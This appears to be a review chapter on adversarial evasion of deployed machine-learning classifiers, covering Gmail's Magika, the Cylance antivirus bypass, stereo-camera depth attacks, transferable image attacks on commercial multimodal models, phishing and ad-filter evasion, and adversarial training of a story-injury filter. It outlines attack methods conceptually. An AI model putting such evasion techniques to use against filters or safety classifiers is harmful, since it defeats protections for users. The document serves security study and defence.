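The team then looked for a defence that Gmail could use. Retraining Magika and keeping the new weights secret reduced the success rate of ten-byte changes to 35% for an attacker with one surrogate model, but attackers who trained more surrogates regained most of their earlier success rate. Changing which bytes the model reads, and keeping the choice secret, failed in the same way. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model had been trained to resist still succeeded almost every time.

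The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes before the classifier reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block of 16 bytes with a secret key, and the classifier learns to recognise file types from the scrambled version. An attacker without the key can't predict what an altered byte will become. Full AES uses at least ten rounds, but each extra round makes the file types harder to learn and lowers accuracy. The single round adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who had trained 512 surrogate models with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes.

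That figure covers only transferred attacks. An attacker who obtained the key could use white-box methods again. An attacker who can query the deployed model directly also does better than one who relies on transfer. Gmail users can send files to their own accounts and see what arrives, but each query tests the whole system and reveals little about Magika itself. Google can replace a leaked key, but would have to retrain the classifier.

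### An antivirus product taken apart

Google chose to release Magika's weights, but a company that installs its classifier on customers' computers also gives outsiders a copy, even if it publishes nothing. In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber analysed Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. They found that the model relied heavily on text strings inside the file and was strongly biased in favour of a particular game. They could change a malicious program's score enough to avoid detection by adding a selected list of strings to the end of the file.

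The bypass of Cylance's AI antimalware adds text to a malicious program, much as spammers add innocent words to email. The added text does nothing when the program runs, so the malware keeps working and the attacker needs neither gradients nor skill in writing malware. The researchers called the bypass "simple and rather amusing", as quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

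The researchers' summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives a success rate of 100% for the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. Cylance's internal tests found a rate of 50%. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports both Cylance's figure and a researchers' figure of about 85%, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. An attacker who can prepare several versions of a file can still succeed if half of them fail.

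Cylance issued a patch three days after the bypass became public. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said the problem was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working, but thought an attacker could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features. It advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as scanning at the mail server. The later Gmail study supports CERT's caution, because each of the simpler repairs to Magika made the attack harder without removing the weakness.

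### Cameras that judge distance

A vehicle that brakes for obstacles must measure its distance from them. A stereo camera does this by comparing pictures taken through two side-by-side lenses. The nearer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two pictures, and the software measures this shift by matching patches of one picture to the other. If the lenses are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in metres is 300 divided by the shift in pixels, so an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels.

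If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a patch of stripes matches as well at a shift of 20 or 40 pixels as at 30, so the software may place the object at 15 or 7.5 metres. An attacker who causes this error violates the system's integrity, even though the output is a distance rather than a label.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. They found it in several sensors, in conventional matching software and in AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and a striped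 fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement gives no error rates, so the results show that the weakness is widespread but not how reliably anyone can exploit it.

Repeating a pattern may not be enough to fool a camera. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a plainly repeated pattern, placed 7 metres away, gave an estimate of 7.1 metres, which is practically correct. Its design adds gaps between the repeated blocks to produce a striped structure. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also treats digital results as insufficient and tests its patches with industrial cameras on a ground vehicle.

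Other physical attacks have produced large errors in commercial equipment. Zhou (2021), in *DoubleStar*, shone two light sources at a DJI drone, which detected a nonexistent obstacle half a metre away. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera. In the affected region, the camera reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. The clean second lens didn't prevent the error, because the camera calculates distance by comparing the two pictures and has no independent estimate to check the result against. Adversarial training also failed to prevent it once the attacker had redesigned the scratch for the retrained model. This attack requires touching the camera, whereas a projector or a striped panel works from a distance.

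### Models that describe images

Commercial multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, have no fixed set of labels, so researchers judge an attack by how the model describes the altered image. The attacker picks a target image and alters a source image until public surrogate models represent the two similarly. The attack succeeds if the commercial model then describes the target scene instead of the source scene.

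*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested an attack on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of images for each. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier method. Newer versions of a model are not necessarily safer. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded on 69.2% of images against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

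These rates depend on how closely the description must match the target. Researchers score the similarity from 0 to 1 and count scores above a threshold as successes. In the tests on five models, the average similarity was 0.542. If all the successes had scored at least 0.9, the average would have been at least 0.60, so some of them must have been looser matches. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a comparison in which four older attacks scored 0% on all six commercial models with a threshold of 0.9. Their average similarities were no higher than 0.06, so a lower threshold would not have raised their success rates much, and a company that had tested its model only with those attacks would have seen almost no danger.

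*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, and all three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), the models described a butterfly as a person resting in bed with cats, though some of them mentioned distorted or composite content in other images. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their attacks, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

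*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that its altered images also misled reverse image search, even after being screenshotted. When given an original and its altered copy side by side, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 answered that they showed different people. But some of the alterations were visible, including a recognisable figure holding a cigarette and legible pieces of words in one image. When a person can also see part of the target scene, a model that mentions it is not entirely wrong, so the image is a doubtful case of an adversarial example.

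### When laboratory results mislead

Laboratory results overstate the danger to a product when the attacker has to succeed many times in a row. A sticker meant to hide an object must work at every distance, and a malicious attachment may have to pass several checks. If a file gets past each of three independent checks half the time, it passes all three only 12.5% of the time. White-box figures also overstate what an outsider can do if the manufacturer keeps the model secret, as the car makers did.

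The same results understate the danger when an attacker needs only one success and loses little by failing. If a spammer sends 60 different altered files, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95%. A sticker on a public stop sign can also succeed without working on most cars, because it stays in place and a vulnerable model will eventually drive past.

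Commercial systems can also be more vulnerable than the research models used to approximate them. The RP2 stickers transferred to academic detectors 18.9% of the time but hid the stop sign from one commercial car in every run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that newer designs take years to reach a car. They could not determine which because outsiders cannot inspect the system.

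## Records of real attackers and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out all the attacks on commercial systems described above. People who evade classifiers for money leave different evidence, such as the advertisements they post and the fake login pages they set up. Their methods are usually cruder, but many of the inputs they produce are still adversarial examples in the broad sense.

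### Altered images in illicit advertisements

Some advertisers use explicit photographs to draw people to gambling sites, illegal pharmacies or sex apps. They print a web address or account name on the picture and must then get it past image filters. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about 4.04 million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and found just over 4,000 such advertisements, about one in a thousand.

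Their program kept only pictures that contained text or a QR code. It then located each person in the picture and checked that region alone for explicit content, because an advertiser has to leave something recognisable to attract viewers. Finally, it ran four widely used detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, on the whole picture and reported the picture if at least one failed to flag it.

The advertisers had added noise or texture, blurred the picture, or converted it to greyscale, which removes the skin colours that many detectors look for. People could plainly see the distortions. Of the reported images, 35.6% evaded all four detectors. The true success rate may be lower, because the program discarded every altered image that all four detectors caught.

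The search was also biased towards visible tricks, because it could flag an image only if its own network still recognised the explicit content. It would have missed a computed change that fooled that network too.

Besides altering the pictures, the advertisers posted from more than 3,500 accounts and took over 1,676 accounts from legitimate users. One campaign used 1,325 images to promote a handful of apps.

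*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested newer image moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and reports that simple transformations still break them.

### Phishing pages that a detector was unsure about

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether criminals use the methods that researchers study. They first searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. The database does include the Cylance bypass, but security researchers carried that out. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning detector of phishing pages, which imitate known companies' websites to collect passwords or other private data.

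In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and staff had to check them by hand. Later papers call these pages "evasions" or "false negatives", which overstates the detector's failure, since it had not classified them as harmless. Most looked unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted.

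Two researchers then examined 100 of the pages and tried to infer how each had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reproduce the counts:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
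| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that criminals have known them for decades. But the table lists only what two people could see. They could not ask the phishers what they had done, and they would have missed a computed change too small to see.

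The way the company chooses pages to check may also hide the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that measures how closely a page resembles the websites of known brands. The detector blocks a page if its confidence that the page is an imitation is high, treats the page as harmless if that confidence is low, and sends it to an analyst only if the confidence is in between. If a phisher pushes the confidence low enough, the analyst therefore never sees the page.

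A phishing page also has to deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from this detector's queue to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Most pages in the queue were poorly made, but some of those shown to participants deceived almost everyone.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues ran two studies with a total of 470 people, who knew that they were looking for phishing. The researchers had altered some of the pages to evade their own detector. Three of the four types of alteration deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. The fourth was typing errors, and participants recognised those pages as phishing more than 80% of the time. They also recognised real phishers' evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, so phishers who use crude tricks may deceive fewer people.

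### Ways around the classifier

Many attackers avoid the classifier. A phishing site can use cloaking, which shows a harmless page to a security company's crawler and the phishing page to a victim. *CrawlPhish* analysed 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019 and found that 31.3% cloaked their pages using code that runs in the visitor's browser. The classifier may then correctly label the page it receives, even though the victim sees a different one.

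In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They had to build their own tool to get past the cloaking. They knew about these messages only because recipients had reported them, so the sample leaves out any message that deceived everyone who received it.

Large platforms also make it hard for attackers to practise against a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system delays its response and combines the results of several layers, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught a message, or even that a model was involved.

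Skilled people can evade a detector without computing anything. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Researchers usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs, which favors the winners, but a criminal might have preferred the faster attack.

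### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that never became public. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Only six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem of attacks on machine learning, and one respondent said it "looks futuristic". When asked which attack would affect them most, two chose adversarial examples and none chose physical adversarial examples such as stickers. Some assumed that common machine-learning libraries or their cloud suppliers already protected them.

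*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents.

Practitioners can report only the attacks they notice. According to Kumar and colleagues, most security engineers could not detect or respond to an attack on a machine-learning system. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that few attacks occurred.

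Practitioners know more about who can access their systems than about who has attacked them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about access to their systems, including the access needed for six common types of attack, one of which was evasion. All six types were possible in some of the systems. But research papers often assumed that attackers could do more than is realistic, such as query the model more times than a real outsider could. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or do neither.

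The systems in the survey also often used fewer input features than those in research. This may help the defender, because an attacker has fewer small changes to add together. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports about 2,200 experiments on network intrusion detectors, in which attacks succeeded much more often when the detector used 123 features than when it used 30.

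Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so their sample may not represent the industry. Even so, they found that evasion is possible in practice but that attackers have less access than researchers often assume, which supports neither extreme in the dispute over threat models.

### The case against studying small changes

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers seldom need an undetectable change and often have a simpler option. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues described attacking their own organisation's deployed systems, which had millions of users and to which they had full access. They similarly concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than computed ones and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that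 combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect but let an attack assume almost anything. Their main example is a published attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. A doctor or nurse hides one forbidden request among other requests chosen to mislead the detector. The attack assumes full knowledge of the detector. Even the version that assumes only partial knowledge of the access logs requires about 30% of a week's entries, or nearly 25,000, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only 140 that week.

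This comparison is a little unfair, since doctors also see some of their colleagues' work, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. Eykholt and colleagues add that the attacker would probably need help from technical staff, who could bypass the detector.

In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy point out a similar difficulty with intrusion detectors: outsiders cannot see their outputs, so they cannot use attacks that depend on queries. An attacker could still prepare traffic on a surrogate model, but the researchers found that regularly retraining the detector on new data could make attacks less effective, even without adversarial training.

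The economic argument is that criminals choose the cheapest method that works. The spammer who added three innocent words to an advertisement, for example, had no software to build. Suppose a phisher earns $5 for each page that gets through, and computed changes would raise the success rate from 20% for crude pages to 60%. Each computed page would then earn an extra $2 on average, so software that costs $20,000 to build would pay for itself only after 10,000 pages.

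### Successful evasion may go unnoticed

Computed attacks may be missing from the records because nobody recognises them. All the collections described above depend on someone noticing something wrong, so an empty incident database is not proof of safety. Despite their paper's title, Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for research on how to recognise such attacks afterwards.

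But missing records are not evidence that computed attacks are common. The advertisements and phishing pages show that crude methods often work, so many attackers have little reason to try anything harder. The records are much better evidence of what attackers commonly do than of what the most capable ones do.

### Tools are getting cheaper

Another reply is that attackers no longer need much expertise. Anyone can download IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the free library that elShehaby and Matrawy used to run the FGSM and PGD attacks. AI agents have also broken some published defences for a few dollars per defence.

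These tools save an attacker only part of the work. The library needs a model to attack, and the agents had the code of the defences they broke. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that building a tool to produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern takes more work than finding the adversarial change.

AI agents can increasingly do that engineering. If an agent reduced the phisher's development cost from $20,000 to $1,000, the software would pay for itself after 500 pages instead of 10,000. The large collections of advertisements and phishing pages date from 2022 or earlier, so they cannot show whether such a change has begun. Of the three replies, this one gives the best reason to expect attackers' methods to change.

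### When a computed change is the cheapest route

For some systems, using gradients to compute a change to the input may already be an attacker's best option. Gmail's file classifier is one example, because its weights were public and an attacker could alter bytes that no recipient would look at. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that even there, a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep the ones that work.

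Attackers who advertise with explicit images have a stronger reason to use computed changes, because blurring makes an advertisement less attractive. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* tested ten images that two commercial detectors had called pornographic, with average confidences of 99.5% and 98.4%. With computed changes added, both detectors labelled all ten "neutral", with average confidences above 90%, although the explicit content was still recognisable. Ten images are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but the result shows that the method can work on products now in use.

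The advertisers on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo could also have computed less visible changes, using the detector Yahoo had made public as a surrogate. The images that researchers found there relied instead on noise, blur and missing colour. Some advertisers may have used computed changes as well, but the search was poorly suited to finding them.

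## When occasional misclassification is tolerable and when it is not

An operator can't know in advance how many people will attack a classifier, but can work out what a given number of attacks would cost. The expected loss over a year is

N × e × c + A × s × d.

The first product covers ordinary use, where N is the number of ordinary cases, e is the error rate and c is the average harm from an error. The second covers attacks, where A is the number of attempted attacks, s is the share that succeed and d is the harm from the error the attacker picks.

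Suppose that a shop uses a classifier to check the photographs that customers send with refund requests. It handles a million honest requests a year and wrongly refuses one in a thousand, which costs the shop an average of 10 cents in staff time. Another 200 people send altered photographs to claim $500 each, and 90% of them succeed. The two losses are

1,000,000 × 0.001 × $0.10 = $100 and 200 × 0.9 × $500 = $90,000.

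The attacks add only 180 errors to the 1,000 ordinary ones, raising the overall error rate from 0.100% to 0.118%. A manager watching that rate would hardly notice, although the loss has grown about 900-fold. Lowering the attackers' success rate by one percentage point would save the shop $1,000, compared with $50 for halving the ordinary error rate.

### Retries

The success rate s in the formula counts attackers who get through in the end, however many tries they need. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then after n tries

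s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 500, s is about 99.3%, so a classifier that withstands 99% of tries stops almost nobody who can try 500 times. To keep s below 10% over 500 tries, the shop would need p to be about 0.02%.

Real tries are seldom independent. If one photograph in 100 can always be altered to fool the classifier and the rest never can, the average success rate per try is still 1%, but an attacker who keeps altering the same photograph has only a 1% chance of success after 500 tries. If instead a tenth of the photographs give a 10% chance per try and the rest give none, the average is the same, but 500 tries on one photograph succeed about 10% of the time. These limits don't apply to an attacker who can switch photographs. An attacker who learns from each answer, as in the score-based attacks described earlier, can do better than the formula predicts. A tester who knows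 only the average success rate per try therefore can't calculate s, and has to run the attack repeatedly against the same target to measure it.

Operators can also limit the number of tries. A cap of five per customer reduces s to 4.9% in the independent case, but a fraudster with 100 accounts has 500 tries again, so the cap depends on recognising accounts that belong to the same person. Operators can make each try more expensive too. At 1% per try, an attacker needs 100 tries on average, so a $500 refund isn't worth pursuing once each try costs more than $5 in fees, time or new accounts.

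### What makes an error rate intolerable

A classifier attracts attackers only if someone gains from a wrong label. Otherwise, A is close to zero and clean accuracy is nearly all that matters. The term d is the size of the harm, which matters most when nobody can reverse it. For example, a shop can sometimes recover a wrongly paid refund, whereas the loss of a healthy organ to unnecessary surgery is permanent.

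Repetition raises the number of successful attacks, since an attacker can reuse any input that works and can find one more easily when retrying takes little effort. A second check lowers the number, because it multiplies s by the share of successful attacks it misses. If the shop's staff caught 80% of the photographs that fooled the classifier, the $90,000 would fall to $18,000, before counting the cost of the staff.

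Insurers have been removing this second check to save money. The US insurance crime bureau NICB's *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud* cites a forecast that companies would handle 70% of standard claims with little or no human involvement by 2025. It also mentions a large British insurer that saw doctored claims photographs quadruple in a year. One company's figure can't establish a trend. Some of those photographs would have deceived a person too, but an insurer without the human check depends entirely on its software to catch the rest.

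### Misses and false alarms

A classifier that screens for harmful inputs can miss a harmful input or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. With most classifiers, the operator can move the threshold to get fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse.

Suppose the shop adopts a stricter threshold, which halves the attackers' success rate to 45% and raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. The shop saves $45,000 in fraudulent refunds and spends an extra $900 on staff time, but it also refuses 9,000 more honest customers. If each of them loses $10, they lose $90,000 in total, twice what the shop saves on fraud. The formula wrongly favors the stricter threshold because c includes only the shop's own costs.

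An operator who counts everyone's costs can set the threshold with a simple rule. Let q be the probability that an input is harmful. Stopping the input is worthwhile when q times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs $500 and a false alarm costs $10, the shop should refuse any request with q above 10/510, or about 2%.

The rule requires q to be accurate, and an attacker tries to make it inaccurate. An attacker who can lower the score at will can respond to a stricter threshold with a slightly larger change, as the spammer did by adding words. Honest customers can't adjust because they don't know that their photographs look suspicious, so much of the burden of a stricter threshold can fall on them.

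### From photo tags to cars

An error rate can be acceptable for one use of a model and not for another. If a phone tags a cat as a dog, its owner can correct the tag in a few seconds and nobody profits from the mistake, so errors of a few per cent are tolerable, even if a researcher could easily produce more of them. The same network would have to meet a higher standard if a platform used it to block explicit advertisements, because the advertisers earn money from pictures that get through.

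Spam meets more of the conditions. The sender gains from getting past the filter, retries are almost free, and one successful message can go to a million people. But each reader loses only a moment and acts as a second check. If each loses ten seconds, a million readers lose about 2,800 hours in total, a nuisance that mail users have long put up with. A phishing message that passes the same filter could cost one reader their savings, so a provider has good reason to accept more false alarms for messages that ask for passwords than for advertisements.

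For malware, an operator can rarely rely on the classifier alone. An attacker can buy the antivirus product and test files in private until one passes, so limiting the number of attempts doesn't help. The attacker can then send that file to many victims, and the harm may be permanent if the file steals their data. A classifier that misses 1% of malware may be acceptable as one of several defenses if the others don't miss the same files.

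Few people gain from making a stranger's car misread a sign, but the harm can be severe, so even ordinary driving demands a very low error rate. A classifier that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a million wrong will make a mistake about every 28 hours. Most such mistakes last a tenth of a second, and software that compares successive frames can discard them. But a sticker can cause the same mistake in frame after frame, as happened when one hid a stop sign from a commercial car in every run. The driver can catch the mistake if the car only displays the sign, but may have no time to intervene if the car brakes or accelerates in response.

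### Doctors, insurers and billing

It is harder to judge whether occasional misclassification is tolerable in medicine, because the person who supplies the input is often a trusted professional whose income depends on the output. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe the motives in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). Many US insurers pay doctors for each service they report with a standard billing code, and use automated fraud detectors to decide which claims to examine. Some doctors respond by upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than they provided.

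The 2019 article found no computed attacks in healthcare, but many cruder efforts to influence insurers' decisions. Some involve no false statement. For example, the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the separate diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Such a claim is an adversarial example only if the correct label is "reject", and the doctor and the insurer disagree about that.

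Other insiders have motives. A doctor who is certain a patient needs a strong painkiller might lower the patient's computed risk score by adding phrases to the record. A drug company could alter post-treatment scans to improve a trial's results. An earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018), also describes a hypothetical insurer that alters mildly abnormal images to avoid paying for surgery.

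The preprint tested how easily such people could change a diagnosis. The researchers built three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems and attacked them using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Clean | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease in photographs of the retina | 91.0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Collapsed lung in chest X-rays | 94.9 | 0 | 15.1 |
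| Melanoma in photographs of moles | 87.6 | 0 | 37.9 |

The surrogates had the same design as the targets, so a real outside attacker would probably succeed less often. Newer networks have similar weaknesses. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites tests in which changes of 0.004, about one step on a 0–255 brightness scale, cut accuracy to 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI scans.

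An adversarial attack requires someone willing to carry it out, as well as a vulnerable classifier. *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019), a blog post published with the 2019 article, said that adversarial attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. Finlayson called attacks on medical images hypothetical because he could find no insurer that used image classifiers to approve claims. He thought many doctors who would never submit a fake image might be comfortable rotating a real one or choosing the most favourable of several. A reviewer would struggle to object, especially in borderline cases on which specialists disagree.

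### Billing software in 2025 and 2026

Since then, software has changed medical billing faster than it has changed medical imaging fraud. AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the notes, and coding tools turn the notes into billing codes. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes a Texas cancer practice where recorded diagnoses rose from an average of 3.0 to 4.1 per visit after doctors started using scribes. They caution that the extra diagnoses may be real ones that busy doctors used to leave out.

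*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted scribes with 867 who did not, all in one Californian health system. The adopters' extra billing was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates, and insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims. Part of the increase came from extra work, since adopters also had 0.8 more visits a week. The rejection rate may have stayed the same because the new claims were accurate or because insurers' checks missed the inflated ones, and the researchers could not tell accurate coding from upcoding.

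Insurers favour the second explanation. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents many of them, linked about $2.3 billion of spending to more aggressive coding with AI. It reported that some hospitals recorded many more cases of anaemia after childbirth without providing the treatment such cases usually need. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reported a later analysis that compared hospitals with similar patients. An association executive said some of the difference might be correct coding but thought upcoding was more likely.

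Hospitals reply that insurers do the same. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a finding by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. Both associations have money at stake. The *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found few independent studies of how accurate the tools are and called their effect on spending uncertain.

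This evidence shows that the motive to defeat an insurer's classifier is strong and that both sides now have the means, but it does not show that anyone has computed inputs to do so. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) puts US healthcare fraud and abuse at $59–84 billion a year and notes that providers and insurers are adopting AI for administrative work. If a hospital adjusted its coding software according to which claims an insurer paid, the software would in effect be running a black-box attack, even if every code had some support in the notes.

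Insurers' responses can also harm honest doctors. According to Dai and colleagues, the insurer Cigna began in October 2025 to automatically lower many claims for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. A doctor who treats a complicated patient but writes brief notes may lose money, while software that writes long notes protects an upcoder. Dai and colleagues recommend making such criteria public and letting doctors appeal. Appeals reduce the harm from false alarms, but public criteria also help anyone who wants to write notes that just meet them.

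The billing motive also weakens the most natural second check on a medical classifier, which is the doctor's own judgment. A doctor who sees a harmless mole labelled malignant can overrule the classifier, but a doctor who altered the picture has no reason to. The 2019 article proposes that cameras store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that investigators can detect later changes. This would expose noise added afterwards, but not a camera angle chosen to fool the classifier or a sticker on the lens, because both affect the image before it is fingerprinted.

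### A classifier meant never to miss

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to train a classifier on a harmless task while counting every miss as a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. There was no perturbation budget, so an attacker could write anything.

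The researchers trained the first version on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote excerpts that described injuries but got low scores, and another language model paraphrased them to produce more. For the last round, the researchers gave the contractors a tool that used gradients to highlight the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

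The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This was a small improvement for a system that must never fail. If a contractor costs $30 an hour, the cost of finding a failure with the tool rose from $6.50 to $13. However, contractors could submit any excerpt that scored below 5%. The final filter used a much stricter threshold of about 0.2%, so finding text that passed it would probably have taken longer.

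At the strict threshold, the final classifier and the version without adversarial training each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 ordinary excerpts. Ordinary testing therefore couldn't reveal any difference in how hard the two were to attack. The miss rate was also not negligible at scale, since 2 misses per 100,000 excerpts would mean about 2,000 in 100 million.

The strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This hardly affected the stories, because the language model could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. Few other uses allow this kind of substitution. If a mail filter blocks a legitimate message or an insurer wrongly refuses a patient's claim, another message or claim can't take its place.

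The failures that remained were mostly less blatant. In small samples, the worst excerpt that fooled the original classifier mentioned a lost hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and when members of the research team used the tool, they found excerpts with direct injuries that the classifier passed. AI companies now use similar classifiers to screen users' requests and their models' answers.

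### The case for worst-case standards

Ziegler and colleagues argue that a system whose single failure could be catastrophic needs a goal other than good average performance. The retry formula supports this argument, because s approaches 100% for any p above zero when an attacker has unlimited tries, and halving p only doubles the number of tries needed. The operator then has to remove the failures or make them too hard to find.

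This argument is sound if its assumptions hold, and private testing of malware comes close to meeting them. But no known classifier resists every input that an attacker might write or photograph, so requiring this of the classifier alone would rule out every known classifier. Operators can often change the conditions the argument assumes more easily than they can improve the classifier, by limiting the number of attempts or having a person confirm irreversible actions. In high-stakes uses, the worst-case standard should therefore apply to the whole system, including the people and rules around the classifier.

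One objection is that people also make mistakes and fall for tricks. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which neither radiologists nor AI models could easily tell generated X-rays from real ones. JUCM, a medical journal, reports that only 41% of the 17 radiologists noticed poor technical quality in the generated images before being warned about them. After the warning, they identified fakes with an average accuracy of more than 70%. Rejecting a classifier for missing fakes that specialists also miss would be unreasonable if the alternative is to rely on those specialists.

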